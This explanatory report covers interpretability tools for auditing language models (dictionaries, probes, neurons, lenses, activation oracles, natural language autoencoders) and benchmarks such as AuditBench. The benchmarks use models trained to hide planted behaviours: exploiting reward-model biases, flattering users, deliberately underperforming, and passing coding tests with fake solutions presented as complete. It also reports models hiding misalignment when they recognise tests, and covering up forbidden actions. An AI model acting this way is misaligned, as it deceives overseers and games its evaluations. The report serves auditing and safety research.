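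The graphs also depend on the training run. Li translated graphs between SAEs with different random starting values by writing each feature of one as a mixture of features of the other. The translation captured 85% of the original graph's squared strength using every feature of the second SAE, but 47% using only the active ones.

The experiments cover models with at most 160 million parameters. The problem also depends on the SAE's design, since the error was only 0.075 for a pair of SAEs without a fixed number of active features. But OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 is a TopK SAE, which fixes that number, so a large budget would not avoid the problem. An auditor with the weights can check any important link by changing the feature and running the model again. For the 48 changes Li timed on a data-centre GPU, this was also 3.5 times as fast as using the corrected graph.

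### When the auditor knows what to look for

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The auditor collects examples with and without some property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and finds the weighted sum of the activation's entries that best separates the two groups. This requires labelled examples but no dictionary.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes on SAE features with probes and other classifiers on ordinary activations. They chose conditions where they expected SAEs to help, including scarce examples, wrong labels and unfamiliar test data. SAEs won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team recalls that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once it found a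 strong simple method to compare them with. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly note that some studies favouring SAEs compared them only with the activations of the last token, which are easy to beat.

Newer SAEs have narrowed the gap. On SAEBench, Noroozi and colleagues' SAEs did better than ordinary activations when a classifier could use only a few numbers as input. This helps if the auditor has to explain the classifier, but a full linear probe isn't limited to a few numbers.

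Smith and colleagues tried Google's own SAE dictionaries on a task closer to an audit. They wanted to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks that appeared only in the final test. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the activations rebuilt by the SAEs also did worse, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded relevant information.

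Direct steering has a similar advantage. The auditor averages the activations for two sets of texts, subtracts one average from the other and adds the difference to the model's activations. CLaS-Bench tests whether steering can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language and stay on topic. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this method scored 84.5 with ordinary activations and 42.3 with SAE features. The two versions used different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap.

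SAEs also did not beat a simpler method on one of Anthropic's own models, despite the company's privileged access and resources. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The simpler method, which used a single pair of contrasting prompts, produced the best direction.

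These results help explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from SAEs in 2025. In March, Smith and colleagues announced that the team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They wrote that their own results would not have been enough to justify the change, but other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for detection, steering and removing knowledge. By December, the team regretted having spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, because nobody could say what a slightly lower error would let an auditor or anyone else do. The team now judges methods by how well they perform on practical tasks and tries the simplest ones first. It did not abandon dictionaries altogether, and Google released Gemma Scope 2 in December.

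### When the auditor does not

Auditors train a probe on examples of the behavior they want to detect, so it cannot find a behavior that nobody suspects. A dictionary needs no such examples, and an auditor can read through the features that are active in a puzzling conversation and notice something unexpected. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for example, found the "CCP alignment" feature in Qwen without searching for political differences.

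Google DeepMind accepts this argument. It calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, citing examples such as extracting a hidden goal and finding that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Smith and colleagues also found SAEs helpful in their own project. The features showed that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets, which a probe could have learned instead of harmful intent. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could spot such flaws about as well, which weakens this as evidence for SAEs.

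An auditor using a dictionary for discovery can form a suspicion from it, then collect examples and test the suspicion with a probe or by direct steering. The dictionary doesn't have to be the best available for this, and Smith and colleagues suggest that it may be worth accepting somewhat lower quality to avoid the high cost of training. However, the dictionary must contain the relevant feature, which a single training run may miss. Since separate runs find partly different features, many of them understandable, an auditor with a small budget may learn more from several cheap dictionaries than from one expensive one.

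## Can an auditor do without a dictionary?

An auditor can do without a dictionary for many purposes. They can read a model's own neurons without training anything, or turn its activations into words with a Jacobian lens, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. Building one of these three tools for a model with 8 to 27 billion parameters costs roughly $10 to just over $1,000 in GPU time, and none of them requires the developer's help. But the tools whose output is easiest to read are the most likely to produce plausible but false statements.

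### Neurons

The MLP in each layer already has the form of a dictionary. In most current models, a neuron reads the residual-stream vector x and computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are learned lists of numbers. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a direction that is the same for every text. Since a can be positive or negative, each neuron can push in two opposite directions, which researchers at Goodfire call its poles. Adding up a × w for all the neurons gives the MLP's output exactly, with no reconstruction error. Because the neurons are part of the model, there is no random seed, and a developer can't quietly leave a neuron out.

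Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed unreadable. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The usual explanation was superposition. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), Cammarata argues that this explanation was wrong.

The argument begins with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which Cammarata and others originally described the phenomenon. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader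 concepts, such as cars in general, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, the small versions should have packed unrelated concepts into single neurons.

Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be stored across several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. No later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated roles.

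The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. Using only a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. However, the comparison passages were random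 text, which made the test easier than near misses would have.

In a further test, Tigges and colleagues checked whether the descriptions capture how strongly a neuron responds. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then supplied activations that a language model had estimated from the description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable drop in prediction quality, though only for strong activations.

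In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) answer three older objections to using neurons. Shone did the work as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers, and Dunlap is at Anthropic. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work had looked only at what activates the neuron.

One objection to doing without a dictionary is that a neuron responds to several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on a question about password-cracking software and on a question about the Gospels. It promotes the token "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates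 this neuron doesn't mention John.

Another objection is that the meaning of a direction changes from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The last objection is that a fact is spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but the neurons involved generally represent related concepts, so a researcher can still interpret them.

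### How many neurons an auditor would have to read

Even when individual neurons are easy to understand, a model can use far too many of them for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%.

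Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000 per token, and the largest needs 21.5%, or about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, by a factor of 1.4 in IBM's Granite to about 6 in Qwen3.

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token, compared with tens or hundreds of active features in a typical SAE. The comparison somewhat favors SAEs, because the 2.9% covers all the layers at once, while researchers usually measure an SAE's damage one layer at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two more directly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. They then used neurons to trace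 how a computation runs through the model.

Goodfire's figure of 320 neurons also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the proportion of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers it to 12% for the same loss.

Expert neurons may also look unusually selective because the router sends each expert only certain kinds of token. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a generic clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

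These results do not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because the study counted neurons without trying to label them. They show that a legible neuron is only a small part of what the model does. As with dictionaries, an average loss can hide rare behaviours. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a similar worry about the choice of test text and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

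Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. On this view, the residual stream compresses many concepts into overlapping directions because the need is greater there, but the same compression in the MLP neurons would cause too much interference. If that is right, an auditor could read the MLPs neuron by neuron but might still want a dictionary for the residual stream.

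Using neurons saves the money spent on training a dictionary, but that was never the main expense. Each layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons. At the earlier estimate of 0.9 cents per label, labelling one layer would cost about $110, or $220 with a separate label for each pole, compared with $150 for a dictionary of 16,384 features. All 36 layers would cost about $4,000, or $8,000 for both poles. An auditor with a specific question can again label only the relevant neurons.

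In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons this way, with an AI agent or a simple similarity search, and used them without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

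### The Jacobian lens

A lens turns an activation from the middle of a model into a list of tokens. The oldest version, the logit lens, takes this activation and applies the step that normally converts the last layer's activations into scores for the next token. This ignores what the layers in between would have done.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes those layers into account. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later activation changes when one number in an earlier activation changes slightly. If J is the table and δ is a small change to the earlier activation, the later activation changes by about Jδ.

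The table is different for every token in every text, because the effect of a change depends on the context. The J-lens therefore uses an average over many positions:

J̄ = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

Multiplying an activation h by J̄ estimates what h tends to contribute to the output across contexts, and the highest-scoring tokens are the lens's reading. If a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a good lens should show "Texas" at a middle layer, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

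A plain average is vulnerable to a few bad positions. Suppose that a direction raises the score for "Texas" by 2, 3 and 1 at three positions, and a noisy calculation at a fourth gives −30. The average is −6, so the lens would treat the direction as evidence against Texas. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, that deals with this problem. It groups similar activations into clusters, calculates an average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these averages using learned weights:

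J⁺⁺ = w₁J̄₁ + w₂J̄₂ + … + wₖJ̄ₖ

In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In the example, a weight of zero for the noisy position's cluster would bring the average back to 2. The J++ lens also uses a different rule for tracing effects backwards through the model, taken from an earlier variant, the R-lens. It filters out tokens that appear in readings for no good reason. The result is still one table per layer, so software for the J-lens can use it without other changes.

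On problems that a model solves through an intermediate step, the J++ lens showed that step more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens did. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this work as preliminary, and a lens that succeeds when the intermediate step is known may still misread an activation whose contents nobody knows. Errors in the J-lens could also affect Shone and Dunlap's work, which used it to interpret what neurons add.

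An outsider could probably afford to build a J-lens. Calculating the tables directly takes one backward pass through the model for every entry in the final activation, which is 4,096 passes for Qwen3-8B. For 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, this takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, which cost about $12, and the same passes supply the tables for every layer. The readings need no labels because they are already words. But a lens can only output single tokens, so it may render a concept like "the user is pretending to be a doctor" as a few loosely related words.

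### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in activations and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the model under study and train a small set of extra parameters, leaving the original ones unchanged.

To use the oracle, an auditor records activations while the original model reads some text. The auditor then writes a prompt with the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes the prompt, the software adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

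h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers have a suitable strength.

The training data contain about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the hidden instructions behind a conversation, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing collections, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones. This last kind needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many examples as the available text allows.

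Training the oracle took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B, or about $20 and $180. The oracle works on modified versions of the same model without retraining, which helps an auditor who has to inspect several.

It is harder to tell whether an oracle's answer comes from the model's internal state. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle could reconstruct that text and answer from it, in which case the auditor might as well have read the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. It also finds faults in the standard training data and suggests partial remedies, including using activations from several layers and text written by the model under study.

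Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by teaching models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods. They then recorded activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name and asked the oracle for the facts, which it could not have got from the text. For the open models, the oracles answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with about 5% without training. The oracles were clearly extracting some information from the activations, but the modified models got over 80% right when asked directly. An oracle is therefore a poor substitute for asking the model, unless the model is unlikely to answer honestly.

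Karvonen and colleagues' oracles also often guess when an activation contains little relevant information, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. The question itself can also suggest an answer. An auditor who asks whether a model represents its user as Russian may get a yes only because the question suggests it. In Anthropic's experiments with oracles, described in the paper on natural language autoencoders below, simple rewording changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. An auditor could check for such effects by asking the same question about activations from unrelated text.

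### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. It resembles an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of the list of coefficients. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training tries to make the average squared error small:

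error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, but R keeps only the layers up to the one h comes from.

An unprepared verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers begin with a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cutoff. They then train the verbalizer to produce Claude's guess from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from that guess. At this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

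In the main training loop, which comes next, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of description that led to a small reconstruction error, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error further. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from where it started. The finished NLAs in the paper explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

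The main training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. That is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,150, excluding the warm start. By the formula used earlier for dictionaries, training an SAE with 65,536 features on one layer of the same model would take about 20 GPU-hours for 500 million tokens and cost $40. Labelling all its features would add about $590, so the main training would cost about twice as much as a fully labelled SAE. The SAE would still be much cheaper for an auditor who labelled only a few hundred features.

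The difference is larger when the auditor uses the tool. Describing one activation in 500 tokens with a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 2.7 × 10¹³ operations, nearly 40,000 times as many as the SAE's encoder needs for the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor would have to choose which tokens to look at and could miss the relevant ones.

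For this money, the auditor gets readable text without having to ask a question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers, and they found such examples in the data. An outside auditor could have formed the same suspicion about an open-weight model, but usually could not have confirmed it this way without the training data.

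An outsider who has the weights can at least test whether a description matters to the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the references to rabbits in the description to references to mice. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house".

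### Plausible but false descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the text did not mention. The rate of false statements stayed roughly level during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and that statements that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true statement tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to settle individual cases. These patterns come from statements about the text, which a person can check against the text itself. They may not hold for statements about what the model suspects or intends, the ones an auditor most wants to verify.

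Part of the problem is that the training objective rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. If the verbalizer wrote "gardening" whenever the text was about tax law, and the reconstructor learned the same code, they would score just as well. The Anthropic researchers looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they depend mostly on the meaning of the words. But this test would not catch the gardening code, because the French word for gardening could still stand for tax law.

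*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment close to this case. It replaced Claude's guesses in the warm start with entirely implausible statements and trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. These NLAs reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as ordinary ones, even though 99.3% of their statements were implausible. A high reconstruction score is therefore no evidence that a description is true. NLAs were somewhat robust to milder changes, such as adding irrelevant statements to the guesses, but the content of their descriptions may still depend a good deal on Claude's initial guesses.

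Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare problems like these with a famous neuroscience experiment. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Many interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as Heap and colleagues found for SAEs. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every finding against an explicit alternative. For an NLA, an auditor could check whether a suspicious statement also turns up in descriptions of ordinary texts, and then test it with a probe or by steering. Results are more encouraging when auditors use NLAs and oracles to look for planted behaviours.

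### Whose tools are they?

None of these tools requires anything from the company that made the model. An auditor can use them to inspect Qwen without asking Alibaba or using text that Alibaba chose. But many of the tools come from Anthropic or people it supports, and Goodfire did much of the recent work on neurons.

| Tool | What someone has to train | GPU cost to build | Main developers | Released for open models |
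|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Nothing | None | Part of the model | All of them |
| J-lens and J++ lens | One table per layer | About $12 for Qwen3-8B (estimate) | Anthropic and its Fellows | Code, lenses and a demonstration |
| Activation oracle | A small addition to a copy of the model | $20 for Qwen3-8B, $180 for Llama 3.3 70B | Truthful AI, universities, Anthropic | Code, trained oracles and a demonstration |
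| NLA | Two language models for one layer | At least $1,150 for Gemma 3 27B | Anthropic | Code and trained NLAs |

Public code makes this dependence less serious. Neuronpedia hosts NLAs for open models, links to the training code, and accepts NLAs that outsiders have trained, so others could continue the work if Anthropic stopped releasing them. Chalnev, an outsider, also reached much the same idea without Anthropic. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes how he trained small additions to Qwen3-8B to make a pair of models that turn an activation into text and back.

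The warm start creates a less obvious dependence. Anthropic's recipe uses a closed Claude model to write the guesses, so an auditor who follows it brings assumptions built into Claude into the inspection of a competitor's model. The auditor could instead use an open-weight model to write the guesses, or train two NLAs with guesses from different models and trust only what both produce.

Anthropic increasingly builds for its own needs. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work by breaking them into components. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, and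 do basic research on how models think and generalise.

Lindsey cites recent models as a reason. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If these trends continue, people who can read only a model's text will miss more, and tools that read activations will matter more. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

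Google DeepMind had announced a similar shift towards practical problems a year earlier. Outside auditors may benefit, since they too usually want to explain a particular behaviour rather than a whole network. But the laboratories will choose problems that arise in their own models, so someone else may have to adapt the resulting tools to Qwen or Kimi.

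## Do these tools help auditors find hidden behaviour?

Tools that read activations have helped auditors find some hidden behaviours that questioning alone missed, but better ways of prompting a model helped more in a large comparison published in 2026. The highest success rates come from comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, though those rates depend partly on how narrowly researchers trained the test models.

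### Tests with a known answer

An auditor who finds no hidden behaviour in a model cannot tell whether there is none or the tools missed it. To test the tools, researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and check the auditors' answers.

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams of people a model with a hidden objective planted in it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. The model had learned to produce whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even if that was bad for the user. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training.

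Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained in two stages. It first learned from text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to go beyond noticing individual behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and find their common cause, which is that the model exploits known errors in reward models.

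Access to the training data was crucial to the early successes, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced auditing agents that could replace the human teams. These agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the planted model, including the invented documents, but failed when the SAE's training text left those documents out. The successful SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search the training data for incriminating passages. An outside auditor who downloads a model usually has neither the data nor an SAE trained on it, and so should not expect the same success.

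In another test, Taylor, Black and colleagues used models that deliberately underperformed on evaluations of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access was not enough to identify those models. But each of these studies used only a few models with planted behaviours, so, as *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out, nobody could tell whether a successful tool would work in general or happened to suit one particular model. Human teams also cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer.

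### Fifty-six planted models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to provide more test cases. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each of which plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

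Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two kinds of training against confession. The researchers planted the behaviour in half the models by training them on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 documents about invented tests of PRISM-4. These documents describe the behaviour without demonstrating it.

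After this training, many of the models readily admitted the behaviour when asked. A model concealing something on purpose would presumably not admit it, so the researchers trained the models to confess less. They used an automated attacker to extract confessions and had another model rewrite the answers to remove them. In the milder training, the model with the planted behaviour learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger training, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Models that had learned from documents still confessed more often than models that had learned from conversations.

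The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the planted model and set its instructions, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with every tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

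This scoring is generous because the investigator knew there was something to find and needed only one correct guess out of ten. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rate does not measure how often an investigator would raise a false alarm about a harmless model.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a prompt generator | 58.0% |
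| Writing the user's messages, with a prompt generator | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a prompt generator | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the generator | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools change how the investigator prompts the model. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, and the model has to continue from them. Another tool has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without conversation formatting. These methods helped only when another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

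Sheshadri and colleagues class these tools as black-box because they don't use activations. But the tools need more control over the prompt than an ordinary chat window gives. An auditor who runs downloaded weights always has that control, so open weights can help even an auditor who never looks inside the model.

Text completion worked mainly on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models trained on conversations. The difference is probably because a model asked to continue raw text tends to produce something like the documents it learned from. An auditor of Qwen can't assume that the model's training text described its hidden behaviours.

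### What the white-box tools added

AuditBench includes five white-box tools: SAEs, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same training. When models had the stronger training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

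Results differed widely between the tools, which the averages don't show. Steering towards honesty scored 11 points lower than chat alone on the easiest group of models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51% there. Most of their gain over chat alone came from activation oracles and from a steering direction based on prompts that elicit confessions. Each of these two beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

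The hardest group was the conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on these models, compared with 51.3% on the easiest group. Nine of the twelve tools did worse on these models than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. If real hidden behaviours are like the ones in this group, an auditor would gain little from any tool in the study.

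SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models. They did best on a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs. Features for AI governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. However, activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs on the same model, and prefilling and text completion with a prompt generator succeeded in 15 each. This was one of the 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so the result may be somewhat inflated.

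The SAE tool was also limited. It used Goodfire's public dictionary for one layer of the original Llama model, which was not trained on activations from the planted models. The investigator received a fixed list of the features active on 50 general questions, after automatic filters had removed apparent noise. It could not choose other text or steer with a feature. A behaviour that appears only when the user claims to work at Anthropic might not activate any relevant feature on those questions. AuditBench therefore shows that a fixed list of this kind helps little, but a human auditor who tests features on texts they choose might do better.

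### Why evidence can go unused

Evidence from a tool does not help if the investigator fails to follow it up. One of the models with a planted behaviour cheats on programming problems that have no solution. Given such a problem with a few test cases, it writes code that only returns the expected answers for those cases, and presents the code as a complete solution. The SAE tool found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of giving the model an impossible problem with test cases, so it missed the behaviour.

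A tool can produce good evidence about a hidden behaviour without making audits more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure the evidence separately, they gave individual tool outputs to a language model that already knew the right answer, and asked it whether each output pointed towards that answer. This test is much easier than an investigation, because an investigator has to think of the right hypothesis among many.

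Investigators also left tools unused or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the investigator never used it. When investigators could prefill responses, they often supplied opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway. The prompt generator avoided both problems by producing many varied prompts in one call.

Tools can also distract the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, the investigator recognised a model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. But it found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with chat alone. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model only about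 a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri.

Investigators can also misread what a tool shows them when it doesn't rely on interpretability, as happened with Petri, which uses only ordinary conversations. Petri's summaries of one model correctly described it becoming steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, but investigators mistook this for flattery.

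A stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. As of late 2026, auditors can use models far more capable than Haiku 4.5, so the success rates are probably out of date. The ranking of the tools may also be out of date, because a strong investigator can write varied prompts without a generator and may be better at interpreting SAE features.

### A return to the hidden objective

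Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on the hidden-objective game with a stronger investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen partly because it had no knowledge of the original study. They trained both the NLA and an SAE only on general text, without the documents about the invented Oxford paper.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden objective planted in a model in 12–15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for investigators without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

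In a typical successful run, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then applied the NLA to the answer. Some of the descriptions called the chocolate a known bias of reward models. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for their common cause. It did not reliably improve the success rate. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of separate habits investigators found.

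Some descriptions even named the Oxford study. The NLA could do this because both its parts began as copies of the planted model, which had learned from the invented documents. An outside auditor could use the same approach, because copying a downloaded model doesn't require its training data. But starting from copies also makes the descriptions harder to interpret, since they might include information from the NLA's own training as well as from the activation. The source hardly matters in this game, because the investigator only has to show that the model has the knowledge, but it would matter to an auditor who wanted to prove that the knowledge caused a particular answer.

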